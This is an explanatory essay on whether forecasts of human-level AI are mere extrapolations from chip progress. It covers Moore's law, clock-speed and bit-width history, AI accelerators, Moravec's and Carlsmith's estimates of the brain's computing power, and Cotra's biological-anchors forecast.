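# Is human-level or superhuman AI near, or is the idea an extrapolation from faster chips?

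## The argument from faster chips and what it is supposed to show

Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, about as well as a capable person. Superhuman AI would clearly outperform the best people at most of that work, whereas a chess program outperforms them at one game. People disagree about whether human-level AI is near, meaning within about ten years, and whether AI would then go far past that level.

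Some sceptics regard the expectation of human-level AI as a bias. They think people watched microprocessors improve exponentially for decades and assumed that intelligence would follow the same curve. If they are right, forecasts of human-level AI are only extrapolations from chip progress. Others think AI could match people soon and then far surpass them, and they base this mostly on evidence other than chip trends. Judging between these views requires knowing what a chip does and how computing power relates to AI.

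### Processors, training and computing power

A processor is the part of a computer that carries out instructions. Each instruction does something small, such as copying a number from memory, adding or comparing two numbers, or jumping to another place in the program depending on the result of a comparison. Calculating a payroll and playing a video both consist of long sequences of these steps, set by the program. A faster processor finishes the sequence sooner but produces the same result. A slow machine with enough memory can run any program that a fast one can, given enough time.

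Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very long formulas full of adjustable numbers called parameters. The computer turns text or an image into numbers, multiplies these by parameters and adds up the products, layer after layer, to produce a prediction, such as a probability for each word that might come next. At first the parameters are random and the predictions are worthless. During training, a program compares each prediction with the word that really came next, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. After enough examples, the predictions become good, and the network follows rules of grammar that no programmer wrote down.

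Researchers measure this arithmetic in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, FLOP/s is the number of operations per second, and training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for language models is six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or word fragment) in the training text. Training a small model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP/s finishes in about 33 hours. A chip a thousand times slower would need almost four years, and in practice nobody would start. Chip speed therefore determines which programs people bother to run, even though it doesn't change the result of a given program.

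Researchers measure the trained network's performance separately, using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 500 mathematics problems with known answers, scored by the percentage right. A good deal of confusion about chips comes from treating FLOP, which measure the amount of computation, as a measure of performance.

"Human-level" is harder to define than any of these. In 2011, Alexander Kruel, who posted on the discussion site LessWrong as XiXiDu, began emailing questions to AI researchers for his *Interview series on risks from AI*. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told him that human-level intelligence is "a largely meaningless phrase". Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, substituted his own test, which was that machines should do around 80% of human jobs at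 least as well as people do. A reader noted under the interview that this test is also open to argument. Counting every occupation equally gives the rarest trade as much weight as truck driving, while counting by number of workers means the weights change whenever machines take over an occupation. Kruel's later questionnaire asked about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. That is a narrower standard than nearly all intellectual work, so dates predicted for one do not apply to the other.

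### The argument in four steps

The inference from chips to minds, the hardware extrapolation for short, goes like this:

1. Chips improve exponentially. The number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years (Moore's law), and the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys grows along with it.
2. The human brain does some finite amount of processing. An exponential curve passes any finite amount, so computers will match the brain's processing power by a date that one can calculate.
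3. A computer with the processing power of a brain will have the intelligence of a person, at once or after a short delay.
4. The curve does not stop at that point. Further improvement carries machine intelligence past the human level and then far beyond it.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made this argument in a widely circulated 1993 essay. He pointed to the "amazingly steady curve" of computer hardware and, "based largely on this trend", expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, quotes the passage in *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI*, alongside an even plainer 1994 statement by a writer named Eder. Eder estimated that the brain had about a million times the raw power of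 the computers of his day, assumed that computer capacity would double every two years or so, and concluded that computers would be as powerful as brains in about 40 years.

Eder's calculation shows why the argument seemed so solid. A factor of a million is 20 doublings, which at two years each take 40 years and give a date of 2034. If he had underestimated the brain by a factor of a thousand, that would add only ten doublings, or 20 years. Because even an enormous error about the brain moves the date so little, a forecaster who knows very little neuroscience can still feel able to name a decade. But the calculation supports the argument only as far as step 2. It gives the year in which a machine matches the brain in operations per second, and neither the factor of a million nor the doubling time shows what that machine would be able to do.

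The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the argument beyond Moore's law. According to his "law of accelerating returns", each generation of technology helps to build the next, so the pace of improvement itself rises. He treats Moore's law as the latest stretch of an exponential that runs back through transistors, vacuum tubes and relays to electromechanical calculators, with a new kind of hardware taking over when the old one reaches its limit. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and, by 2045, the singularity, his name for the point at which machine intelligence so far exceeds ours that human life changes beyond recognition. He repeated both dates in 2024. He thought researchers would obtain the software by scanning the brain and working out its methods, which is an additional premise that growth in transistor counts does not support.

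Forecasters had a respectable reason to extrapolate from trends. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) mentions a retrospective analysis of more than 1,000 technology forecasts, in which models and quantitative trends tended to beat expert opinion at both short and long range. The same article warns that such methods are difficult to use for human-level AI. One obstacle is that there was no agreed unit for measuring intelligence, so people who wanted a trend used the growth in transistor counts.

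### The sceptical case

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, came out in 1971. It handled 4 bits (binary digits) at a time and ran at about 740 kilohertz, or 740,000 cycles per second. An ordinary laptop processor now handles 64 bits at a time, sixteen times as many, and runs several thousand times as fast, at several gigahertz, or several billion cycles per second. No processor along the way started to understand anything. A new chip running a payroll program from 1975 produces the same payroll, only sooner. The sceptic accepts that chips have improved, but sees this as growth in processing power rather than intelligence, and asks why the next thousandfold improvement should put intelligence into the processor itself when half a century of improvement on this scale has put none there.

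When *IEEE Spectrum* asked the psychologist Steven Pinker about the singularity in 2008, he said that sheer processing power is "not a pixie dust" that magically solves every problem. Armstrong, who does not think human-level AI is impossible, reviewed the published arguments on both sides and named "Moore's Law hence AI!" as the weakest one in its favour. He mainly objects to step 3. He writes that the people who make these predictions very rarely try to show why a computer with the memory or the operations per second of a human brain would suddenly give rise to an AI. He gives the roboticist Hans Moravec a little credit for supposing in 1977 that software would keep pace with hardware, but asks what common scale could make the two comparable, and where Excel 2003 would fall on a scale of hardware. He argues that anyone who grants that software matters ought to model its progress.

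Some researchers Kruel interviewed made a milder version of the same distinction. Pei Wang, who was trying to build general-purpose AI, expected machines to gain on people in hardware and knowledge, and so to solve more problems. But he said in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3* that he saw no evidence that an AI could be "substantially better" in the principles that define intelligence. Wang concedes more than Pinker, since solving more problems is most of what anyone wants from intelligence. In the same interviews, William Uther objected to placing intelligence on a single scale, because AI already played chess better than the best humans but no robot could clean up a child's messy bedroom.

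A defender of the extrapolation can answer the argument from the 4004. Step 3 predicts human intelligence only when a machine matches the brain's processing power, so a machine with a millionth of that power should have been unintelligent, as it was. The history of the microprocessor therefore refutes the idea that intelligence grows gradually with speed alone, but leaves open what happens when machines come close to the brain's processing power. On this defence, however, the theory made no prediction that anyone could have checked during the decades when people believed it.

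Faster hardware alone cannot make blind search a practical route to AI. One reader commenting on Armstrong's post argued that it eventually would, with no new ideas about software, because computing power keeps doubling and theorists already have designs for an agent that would behave intelligently given enough computation. The best known, AIXI, in effect considers every possible program that could explain its observations. Another reader replied that exponential growth in computing power is negligible compared with the combinatorial growth of such a search. The arithmetic supports the second reader. There are 2ⁿ possible programs that are n binary digits long, so each extra digit doubles the work. Forty years of Moore's law multiply computing power by a million, which is enough to search programs only 20 digits longer, or about two and a half characters of text. For more computing power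 to produce more intelligence, some method has to use it far more efficiently than blind search does.

Hardware still matters. Another comment under *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI* gives the example of computers stuck at the level of the 1970s. Even the most efficient method for human-level AI might then be too demanding to run, or even to experiment with. The sensible part of the hardware argument is that enough computing power may be necessary but not sufficient. Moore's law bears only on how much computing power is available, while the timing of human-level AI would also depend on how good the known methods are and how much computing power they need.

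### Why people believe a forecast, and whether it is true

Even if the sceptics are entirely right about where the belief came from, it could still be true. A child who in 1960 expected men on the Moon within ten years because he had read about it in a comic had a worthless reason, but he was right. Refuting an argument removes only the support that the argument gave. How likely the conclusion is then depends on the rest of the evidence.

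Evidence raises the odds of a hypothesis to the degree that the evidence is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The move from 4-bit to 64-bit processors is about as likely whether or not human-level AI will exist within ten years, since chip makers had customers to satisfy either way. So it should leave the odds of human-level AI within ten years roughly where they were. Learning that many believers relied on it should also leave the odds there, and certainly gives no reason to lower them.

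The charge of bias does have force in one situation, when someone who cannot assess the evidence defers to experts who can. How much the experts' agreement is worth then depends on how they reached their views. If a hundred experts name similar dates and all of them got those dates from the same chart of transistor counts, their opinions amount to one weak argument.

The people Kruel interviewed gave mixed reasons for their dates. Abram Demski, then a doctoral student in computer science, gave even odds of human-level AI by 2027. He put most of his probability between 2020 and 2030 because hardware able to simulate the brain would become widely available then, and he thought AI would need less than that. This is close to the standard extrapolation from faster chips. But he also allowed five to ten years for software to catch up, and said he would have allowed longer if the field had not seemed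 to be making good progress, which is a judgement about research. He warned that his figures had doubled and halved within minutes as he thought about them. J. Storrs Hall used Moore's law to explain how easily an AI might improve itself. In 1970, he said, all the world's computers together might just have run one human-equivalent program, while by 2050 computation would be extremely cheap. Hall gave even odds of AI as good as people at science and engineering by 2030. Wang, who thought hardware had no bearing on the principles of intelligence, also said 2030. A handful of emails cannot establish what the whole field thought, but they do show that a date alone does not reveal whether the person who gave it was relying on faster chips.

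The sceptic's own belief has origins as well, and a habit of disappointment with earlier forecasts can mislead as much as a habit of exponential growth. To settle whether the forecast is true one has to look at the chain itself, which has these links:

- Chip measures: whether bit width, clock speed and transistor counts track anything relevant to intelligence.
- The brain: whether anyone can say how much computing power matches it, and what such a match would imply.
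- The growth of computing power: where the computing power for AI comes from, now that it takes far more than a faster processor, and what could stop the growth.
- Conversion into performance: whether training turns additional computing power into better results at a known rate.
- Measured ability: how current systems compare with people on actual work.
- Room above the human level: whether anything prevents a machine that equals people from going far beyond them.

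## What clock speed, bit width and transistor counts measure

People who say that chips have improved exponentially may mean bit width (the number of bits a processor handles in one operation), clock speed (the number of cycles it runs per second) or the number of transistors, the electronic switches on the chip. All three have grown greatly since 1971, but bit width and clock speed had levelled off by about 2005, while chip makers kept adding transistors. Of the three, only the transistor count has much to do with recent AI.

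### Bit width

A processor that is n bits wide can tell 2ⁿ values apart in one operation. The Intel 4004 could count from 0 to 15, which suited the desk calculator that Intel designed it for, because one decimal digit fits into four bits. Later chips were wider:

| Width | Values in one operation | Additions needed for a 64-bit sum | Early example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 16 | 16 | Intel 4004 (1971) |
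| 8 bits | 256 | 8 | Intel 8008 (1972) |
| 16 bits | 65,536 | 4 | Intel 8086 (1978) |
| 32 bits | about 4.3 billion | 2 | Intel 80386 (1985) |
| 64 bits | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1 | AMD Opteron (2003) |

A 4-bit chip such as the 4004 adds long numbers the way a child adds in columns. It adds the lowest four bits, then the next four plus the carry, and so on. It needs sixteen of these additions to get the 64-bit sum that a laptop gets in one.

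Bit width also affects how much memory a chip can easily use. Every location in memory has a number, its address, and a 32-bit address can pick out about 4.3 billion locations, or four gigabytes. Ordinary PCs moved to 64 bits largely because programs needed more memory than that. But designers can work around this limit by sending a long address in pieces, as the 4-bit 4004 did with its 12-bit addresses.

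Alan Turing pointed out in 1950 that a computer's speed doesn't limit which programs it can run, as Lu, an engineer at the AI company NovuMind, recalls in *AI, Native Supercomputing and the Revival of Moore's Law* (2017). In *Linux/4004* (2025), the programmer Dmitry Grinberg tested this by starting Linux, a modern operating system, on a real 4004. Linux needs a 32-bit processor, so he wrote a program for the 4004 that simulates one. The 4004 has no instruction for the logical operation AND, so the program looks up the answers in tables. By his figures, the 4004 carries out roughly 1,200 of its own instructions for each instruction of the simulated chip, and Linux takes 4.76 days to start.

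Grinberg's first working version would have needed 8.9 days. He cut almost half of that on the same chip at the same clock speed by rewriting his program and removing parts of Linux that he didn't need. For example, support for very large disks uses 64-bit numbers, which the imitated 32-bit chip has to handle in pieces. Removing that support cut the time from 5.33 to 4.81 days. A wider chip would have saved the same kind of work while running the same Linux.

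### Clock speed

A processor works in time with a regular electrical pulse, its clock. How long a program takes depends on the clock and on two other things:

running time = number of instructions × cycles per instruction ÷ clock speed

Most instructions on the 4004 take eight cycles, so its 740,000 cycles a second allow at most 92,500 instructions. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues at Stanford put the actual rate at 60,000 a second in *CPU DB*, a paper on their database of processor history. A modern processor core often completes several instructions per cycle, so two chips with the same clock speed can differ many times over in how much work they do.

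Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, cite an estimate that processors became about 400,000 times faster between 1971 and 2016. Clock speed rose from 740 kilohertz to 4 gigahertz, which accounts for a factor of about 5,400. The remaining factor of about 74 came from greater bit width, fewer cycles per instruction and more work done in parallel.

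Clock speeds rose fairly steadily for three decades. Hackaday, a website for electronics enthusiasts, lists the Motorola 6800 of 1974 at 1 megahertz (a million cycles per second) and the fastest version of the Motorola 68000 of 1979 at 8 megahertz. According to Lu, a typical processor ran at 6 megahertz in 1982 and at 3 gigahertz in 2005, a 500-fold increase in 23 years, or a doubling about every two and a half years. Had that rate continued after 2005, a processor in 2026 would run at nearly 900 gigahertz, but the fastest desktop chips reach about 5 or 6.

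Hackaday took this as proof that Moore's law had ended around 2005. A reader objected in the comments that the law had never been about clock speed, and that the transistor counts in the article's chart were still on trend. Even people who know chips well confuse these measures, and a forecast of machine intelligence based on "Moore's law" can contain the same mistake.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

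The power that a chip uses for switching is roughly

power = capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

where capacitance is the amount of electric charge it takes to raise the voltage by one volt. Nearly all of this power turns into heat. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink transistors without making chips hotter. If engineers make a transistor 30% smaller in each direction, its capacitance falls by 30% and it can switch about 40% faster. If they also lower the voltage by 30%, each transistor uses about half as much power. It also takes up half the area, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same. Engineers call this Dennard scaling. It gave chip makers twice as many transistors and a faster clock with every generation, at no cost in heat.

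It depended on lowering the voltage each time, and by about 2005 this was no longer possible. A transistor turns on when its voltage passes a threshold. To run at a lower supply voltage without becoming slow, it needs a lower threshold, and then more current leaks through while it is supposed to be off. The leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. Once the voltage was stuck, another round of shrinking had very different effects:

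| Effect of one 30% shrink | Voltage falls by 30% | Voltage fixed, clock 40% faster | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Area per transistor | × 0.5 | × 0.5 | × 0.5 |
| Heat per square millimetre | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

If the heat from chips doubles with every generation, they soon become impossible to cool. Intel cancelled two planned processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004 for this reason. As the last column shows, heat becomes a problem even at a constant clock speed if all the transistors are in use.

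Ordinary processors improved much more slowly afterwards. In Neil Thompson's data, microprocessor performance rose by 52% a year from 1994 to 2003, 23% from 2003 to 2011, 12% from 2011 to 2015 and only 4% from 2015 to 2018. At 52% a year performance doubles in about 20 months, and at 4% it takes almost 18 years. Thompson and Spanuth report that growth in performance per dollar also slowed, from 48% a year between 2000 and 2004 to less than 10% a year after 2008.

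### Transistor counts

Transistor counts kept rising, from 2,300 in the 4004 to 560 million in a Core processor of 2010, according to Intel. That is almost 18 doublings in 39 years, or one about every two years and two months, close to the usual statement of Moore's law.

Gordon Moore extrapolated his 1965 prediction from a graph with four real data points, for chips with 8, 16, 32 and 64 components, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks points out in *The End of Moore's Law*. Moore extended the line ten years, and the trend held. So a forecast isn't wrong just because it extrapolates from a trend.

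Brooks explains why the number of components on a chip could keep doubling. A digital circuit only has to distinguish yes from no. He compares this to asking whether there is a pile of sand on a table, which still has the same answer after half the sand is removed, and then half of what is left. Engineers could therefore keep shrinking the parts without losing information, up to a limit that Brooks compares to a single grain. Moore warned that his trend would not apply to things like storing energy, where a given amount takes a certain number of atoms. Brooks's explanation covers component counts and gives no reason to expect intelligence to double with them.

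More transistors make a program faster only if designers turn them into something useful, such as memory close to the processor, circuits that guess which instruction will come next, or more units that calculate at the same time. After 2005 they mostly added cores, which are complete processors side by side on one chip. But extra cores help only if the work can be split up. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, even an unlimited number of cores can make it at most ten times faster.

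Heat also limits how many cores a chip can run. Lu describes how two rounds of shrinking fit four times as many cores onto a chip, but the power supply and cooling allow only half of them to run. A third round fits eight times the original number, but only a quarter can run, so the number of working cores is still twice the original. Engineers call the idle part of the chip dark silicon.

### What AI chips did instead

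Neural networks happen to suit chips of this kind. Thousands of the multiplications in a network can go on at once, because none has to wait for another's result. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which chip makers developed to draw the images in video games, were already good at this. For a chip of this type, the most it can do per second is

throughput = number of units × operations per unit per cycle × clock speed

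Thompson and Spanuth compare an Intel Xeon server processor with Nvidia's P100 GPU. The Xeon does 28 calculations at a time at up to 3.5 gigahertz, or 98 billion a second if each takes one cycle. The P100 does 3,584 at a time at 1.1 gigahertz, or about 3.9 trillion a second. That is about 40 times as many calculations per second as the Xeon, at less than a third of the clock speed.

This comparison overstates the GPU's advantage, because a Xeon core can also apply one instruction to several numbers at once, and the figure of 28 leaves that out. Tests on real programs give a better idea of the difference. Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in the result because it sells GPUs, reported that they ran a plasma physics program 5 times as fast as ordinary processors, and an image-recognition network more than 35 times as fast. On work that can't be split up, the GPU is slower than the Xeon.

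Google went further with its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip that does little except the arithmetic of neural networks. The second version, from 2017, has two square grids of 128 by 128 units, 32,768 in all. In each cycle every unit multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which counts as two operations. The clock runs at 700 megahertz, slower than many home computers in 2001. The throughput is then

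32,768 × 2 × 700 million ≈ 46 trillion operations per second

which agrees with the chip's published peak. Google's seventh version reaches about 2,300 trillion.

An ordinary processor uses most of its energy on work other than arithmetic. Fetching and managing one instruction typically takes an estimated 20 to 40 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes about 1. In a TPU, one instruction starts thousands of multiplications, and the multiplying units pass numbers directly to their neighbours. Control circuits take up about 30% of a core in Intel's Skylake design, compared with 2% of the second TPU.

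Memory often keeps such chips from reaching their peak throughput. Fetching a number from a separate memory chip can take more than a thousand times as much energy as multiplying it, and the arithmetic units sit idle until it arrives. The P100 therefore has almost ten times the Xeon's memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can move to or from memory per second. The throughput formula gives an upper limit, and real programs usually run well below it.

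AI chips have also come to use numbers with fewer bits. Researchers used to train neural networks mostly with 32-bit numbers. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 ran twice as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 32-bit ones, its Hopper chips of 2022 added an 8-bit format, and its Blackwell chips of 2024 added a 4-bit one. Shorter numbers take less memory and less time to move. Multiplying them also takes much smaller circuits, because halving the number of digits in both numbers cuts the single-digit products in long multiplication to a quarter.

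Four bits distinguish only 16 values, as they did in the 4004. That is too few for payroll figures, but a neural network adds up thousands of products at a time, and many of the rounding errors cancel out. Engineers also let a group of numbers share a scaling factor, so that the 16 values cover the range the group needs. They keep the running totals in a wider format, and the chips still use long memory addresses.

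The switch to narrower number formats makes advertised speeds hard to compare. A chip may do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but that doesn't make it twice as fast at 16-bit work. A plot of the highest advertised speed for each year therefore partly reflects the change in format.

### The advances in AI came after the plateau

Neither clock speed nor bit width measures intelligence, as sceptics point out. If they did, a 64-bit processor running payroll at 5 gigahertz would be more intelligent than an AI chip doing 4-bit arithmetic at a lower clock speed. But sceptics can't explain recent AI advances as continued growth in either one, because clock speeds had levelled off and 64-bit processors had reached ordinary PCs years before those advances began.

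That run is usually said to have begun in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet, a contest in which programs label photographs. Thompson and Spanuth give its error rate as 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's best program. AlexNet's developers trained it on GPUs, and every later winner up to the time of Thompson and Spanuth's paper also used neural networks on GPUs. At the time of AlexNet's win, ordinary processors were improving by about 12% a year, and that rate soon fell to 4%. If AI progress had depended on clock speed, it should have been slow in this period.

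Transistor counts give a sceptic a much better argument, because they did keep growing and chip designers used the extra transistors to build parallel units. Thompson and Spanuth think neural networks would still be stagnating without faster hardware, since researchers had lost interest in them after the mid-1990s partly because the computers of the time couldn't handle even modest networks. However, ordinary processors also got more transistors and gained little from them. The larger gains came from combining a method whose work splits into thousands of parallel pieces with a chip designed for such work.

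The end of rapid gains in clock speed may even have helped AI. Brooks recalls several attempts to build different kinds of computer, including the Lisp Machine and the Connection Machine, which grew out of MIT's AI laboratory, and Japan's fifth-generation project. All of them failed because ordinary processors soon overtook them. If a special chip is ten times as fast as an ordinary one at some task, ordinary chips that improve by 48% a year catch up in about six years, but at 8% a year they need about thirty. Once ordinary processors were improving more slowly, it made sense to spend tens of millions of dollars designing a special chip like the TPU.

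Computing power no longer follows a single curve that can be extrapolated. Thompson and Spanuth describe a "fast lane" for work that suits specialized chips and a "slow lane" for everything else. The steady hardware curve that Vernor Vinge described in 1993 split this way about twelve years later. Ray Kurzweil's version has proved more accurate because he expected a new kind of hardware to take over when an old one reached its limit. Parallel chips did take over from faster clocks, but only for certain kinds of work. AI chips still give more arithmetic per dollar each year, but this matters for human-level AI only if that kind of arithmetic can produce it.

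## Comparing computers with the human brain

A forecaster who uses the growth of arithmetic per dollar to predict when human-level AI will arrive has to know how much arithmetic it needs. The obvious comparison is with the brain, the only working example of human-level intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec spent more than twenty years refining this comparison, and most later forecasters who use it either build on his method or react against it.

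### From the retina to the whole brain

A brain has no clock speed to look up, so Moravec started with the retina, a part of the nervous system whose work engineers could already imitate. This layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye picks out edges and movement in an image before it passes signals to the brain. Robot vision programs do much the same thing.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that the retina makes a million such detections ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each, so a computer would match the retina with

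1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

Hans Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of that. But he saw no reason to use a $20 million machine for work a person could do, so he estimated when the same computing power would cost about $1,000. He extended a chart of 150 computers built since 1900 and expected home computers to reach that power before 2030.

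Scaling from the retina to the brain is the shakiest step. By the paper's figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, or 1,000 times as many, so scaling by neuron count would have given 10¹². Moravec explains in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he preferred to scale by volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. That is sensible, but it assumes that a larger neuron does proportionally more computing.

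Moravec thought chess supported his figure of 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the human brain. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second to match that, a thirtieth of his figure, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and if Deep Blue had been ten times slower, one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible. In 2009 a program called Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a grandmaster-level performance. Because its method was better, it needed to examine fewer than 20,000 positions a second, less than a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate.

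Moravec's estimates changed a good deal over the years:

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Operations per second | When he expected the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching operations in the brain | 10¹² | In ten years, with a project on the scale of Apollo |
| Late 1970s | Same | 10¹² | In about 20 years, in a supercomputer |
| 1988 | Retina, scaled by neuron count | 10¹³ | Before 2010 in a supercomputer, by 2030 in a personal computer |
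| 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ | Before 2030 in a home computer |

His figure for the brain rose a hundredfold, which adds about 13 years to the forecast at one doubling every two years. But his predicted date moved more than 40 years later, mostly because he changed his view of what anyone would pay for such a machine.

### Four ways to estimate the brain's computing power

The fullest review of the question is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith considered four methods, which don't all measure the same thing.

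His main method counts signals. Neurons communicate mostly through brief electrical pulses, or spikes, which cross from one cell to the next at junctions called synapses. The brain has some 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and an average neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times per second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes cross synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each, it needs

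10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

for the whole brain. Carlsmith argues that the brain's other signalling processes, such as slower chemical ones, wouldn't add much. The range is wide because nobody knows how much detail inside a neuron matters for thinking.

The second method, Moravec's, starts with a part of the brain whose work a program can already do, and scales up the computing power the program needs to the size of the whole brain. This avoids modeling the biology inside the cells, but it depends on the program doing the same job as that part and on the rest of the brain being similar.

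Carlsmith also uses physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computation. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Its real rate could be far lower, because it may use much more than the minimum energy per bit. The fourth method estimates how much information moves around the brain, then how much arithmetic a computer with the same internal traffic would typically do.

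In a summary that Open Philanthropy published, Carlsmith says he consulted more than 30 experts and considers it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain, given the right software. He doesn't claim that anyone has that software.

The seventh version of Google's TPU has a peak speed of about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is 23 times Moravec's estimate for the brain and more than twice Carlsmith's middle estimate. It would take 43 of these chips to reach 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. However, Moravec was counting general-purpose instructions, which are harder to speed up than the arithmetic of neural networks. He also allowed one byte of memory for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes. The TPU has 192 gigabytes, about a five-hundredth of that.

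Still, such chips are plentiful. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to a November 2026 entry in *Our latest work*, a list of findings by Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends. Those TPUs have the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If the human brain also does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one company shipped the processing power of two million brains in three months.

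### The hardware came first

Moravec's hardware forecasts were roughly right. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10¹³ operations per second before 2010. Virginia Tech did it in 2004 by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers, which cost about $6 million. His 1998 forecast of 10¹⁴ operations per second in a $1,000 machine has also held up, at least for neural networks. In 2025, Nvidia launched a $999 graphics card that exceeds this speed with 16-bit numbers.

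As far as the published record shows, Moravec predicted the supercomputer for 2010, though critics sometimes say he predicted human-level AI for that year. In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 article, he expected machines with 10¹⁴ instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. His 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* was bolder. It put the gap between computers and brains at a factor of a million, argued that ten years could close it, and suggested human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade".

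Supercomputers passed 10¹³ operations per second in the 2000s without producing the predicted human-level AI. Moravec had already offered an explanation. He wrote that supercomputers were busy with physics, and AI researchers had to use what they could afford. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful from 1960 to 1990, but a typical AI program still ran at around a million instructions per second because research groups bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. On his scale, that is less computing power than a housefly has. He therefore considered the failure of early AI weak evidence of what would happen once researchers had enough computing power.

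His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, disagreed. McCarthy thought the computers of the time were already fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. He joked that this would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Both men were partly right. Neural networks did need far more computing power than McCarthy's generation had, but running a 1970s program on a modern chip wouldn't have turned it into a neural network.

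Moravec's date also left out the computing power needed for training. He foresaw that large computers at the factory would train robots, which would then run on much smaller ones, and he guessed that the large computers might be a thousand times as powerful. But he based his date on the power needed to run a mind. That much power isn't enough without training, since a newborn's brain has the processing power of a person but can't do any intellectual work yet.

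A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in its first twenty years, which are about 6 × 10⁸ seconds. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 took around 10²³ FLOP, a sixth of that, but the model had far less than a sixth of a capable adult's ability in most kinds of work. Either its training method used computing power much less efficiently than a child's brain does, or evolution had already provided much of what the child would otherwise have had to learn. A forecast therefore has to estimate the computation needed for training separately from the computation the brain does.

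### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, tried to do this in a 2020 report. She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her model estimates how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when someone could afford it.

For the first part she used several biological comparisons, the "anchors" of the title. One was the childhood calculation above. Another added up all the computation in the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution, most of it in roundworms, and came to more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP. The most important ones started from a neural network about as large as a brain and estimated the cost of training it:

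training compute = FLOP/s to run the network × seconds per training example × number of examples

The middle term is the horizon, which is how long the system must act before it finds out whether it did well. Suppose, for illustration, that the network runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and needs 10¹³ examples. Training then takes 10²⁸ FLOP if the horizon is one second, 3.6 × 10³¹ if it is an hour, and about 3 × 10³⁵ if it is a year. Cotra also allowed for human designs being less efficient than biological ones. She then weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them and combined them into one probability distribution.

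The second part multiplies three trends: what companies will spend on a training run, how many FLOP a dollar buys, and how much better algorithms reduce the number of FLOP a task needs. The product is effective compute. If it grows by the same factor every year,

years to wait = log(compute required ÷ compute available) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Cotra's median came out in the early 2050s.

This improved on Moravec's approach because the calculation now included the method and the training. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the prospect of superhuman AI since the 1990s, thought it still repeated Moravec's mistake. He argued in 2021 that the arrival date depends on how much hardware there is, how much people know about building AI, and how much hardware it takes at each level of knowledge. In his view, only the amount of hardware follows a clear trend, and the other two are so uncertain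 that estimating hardware carefully doesn't help.

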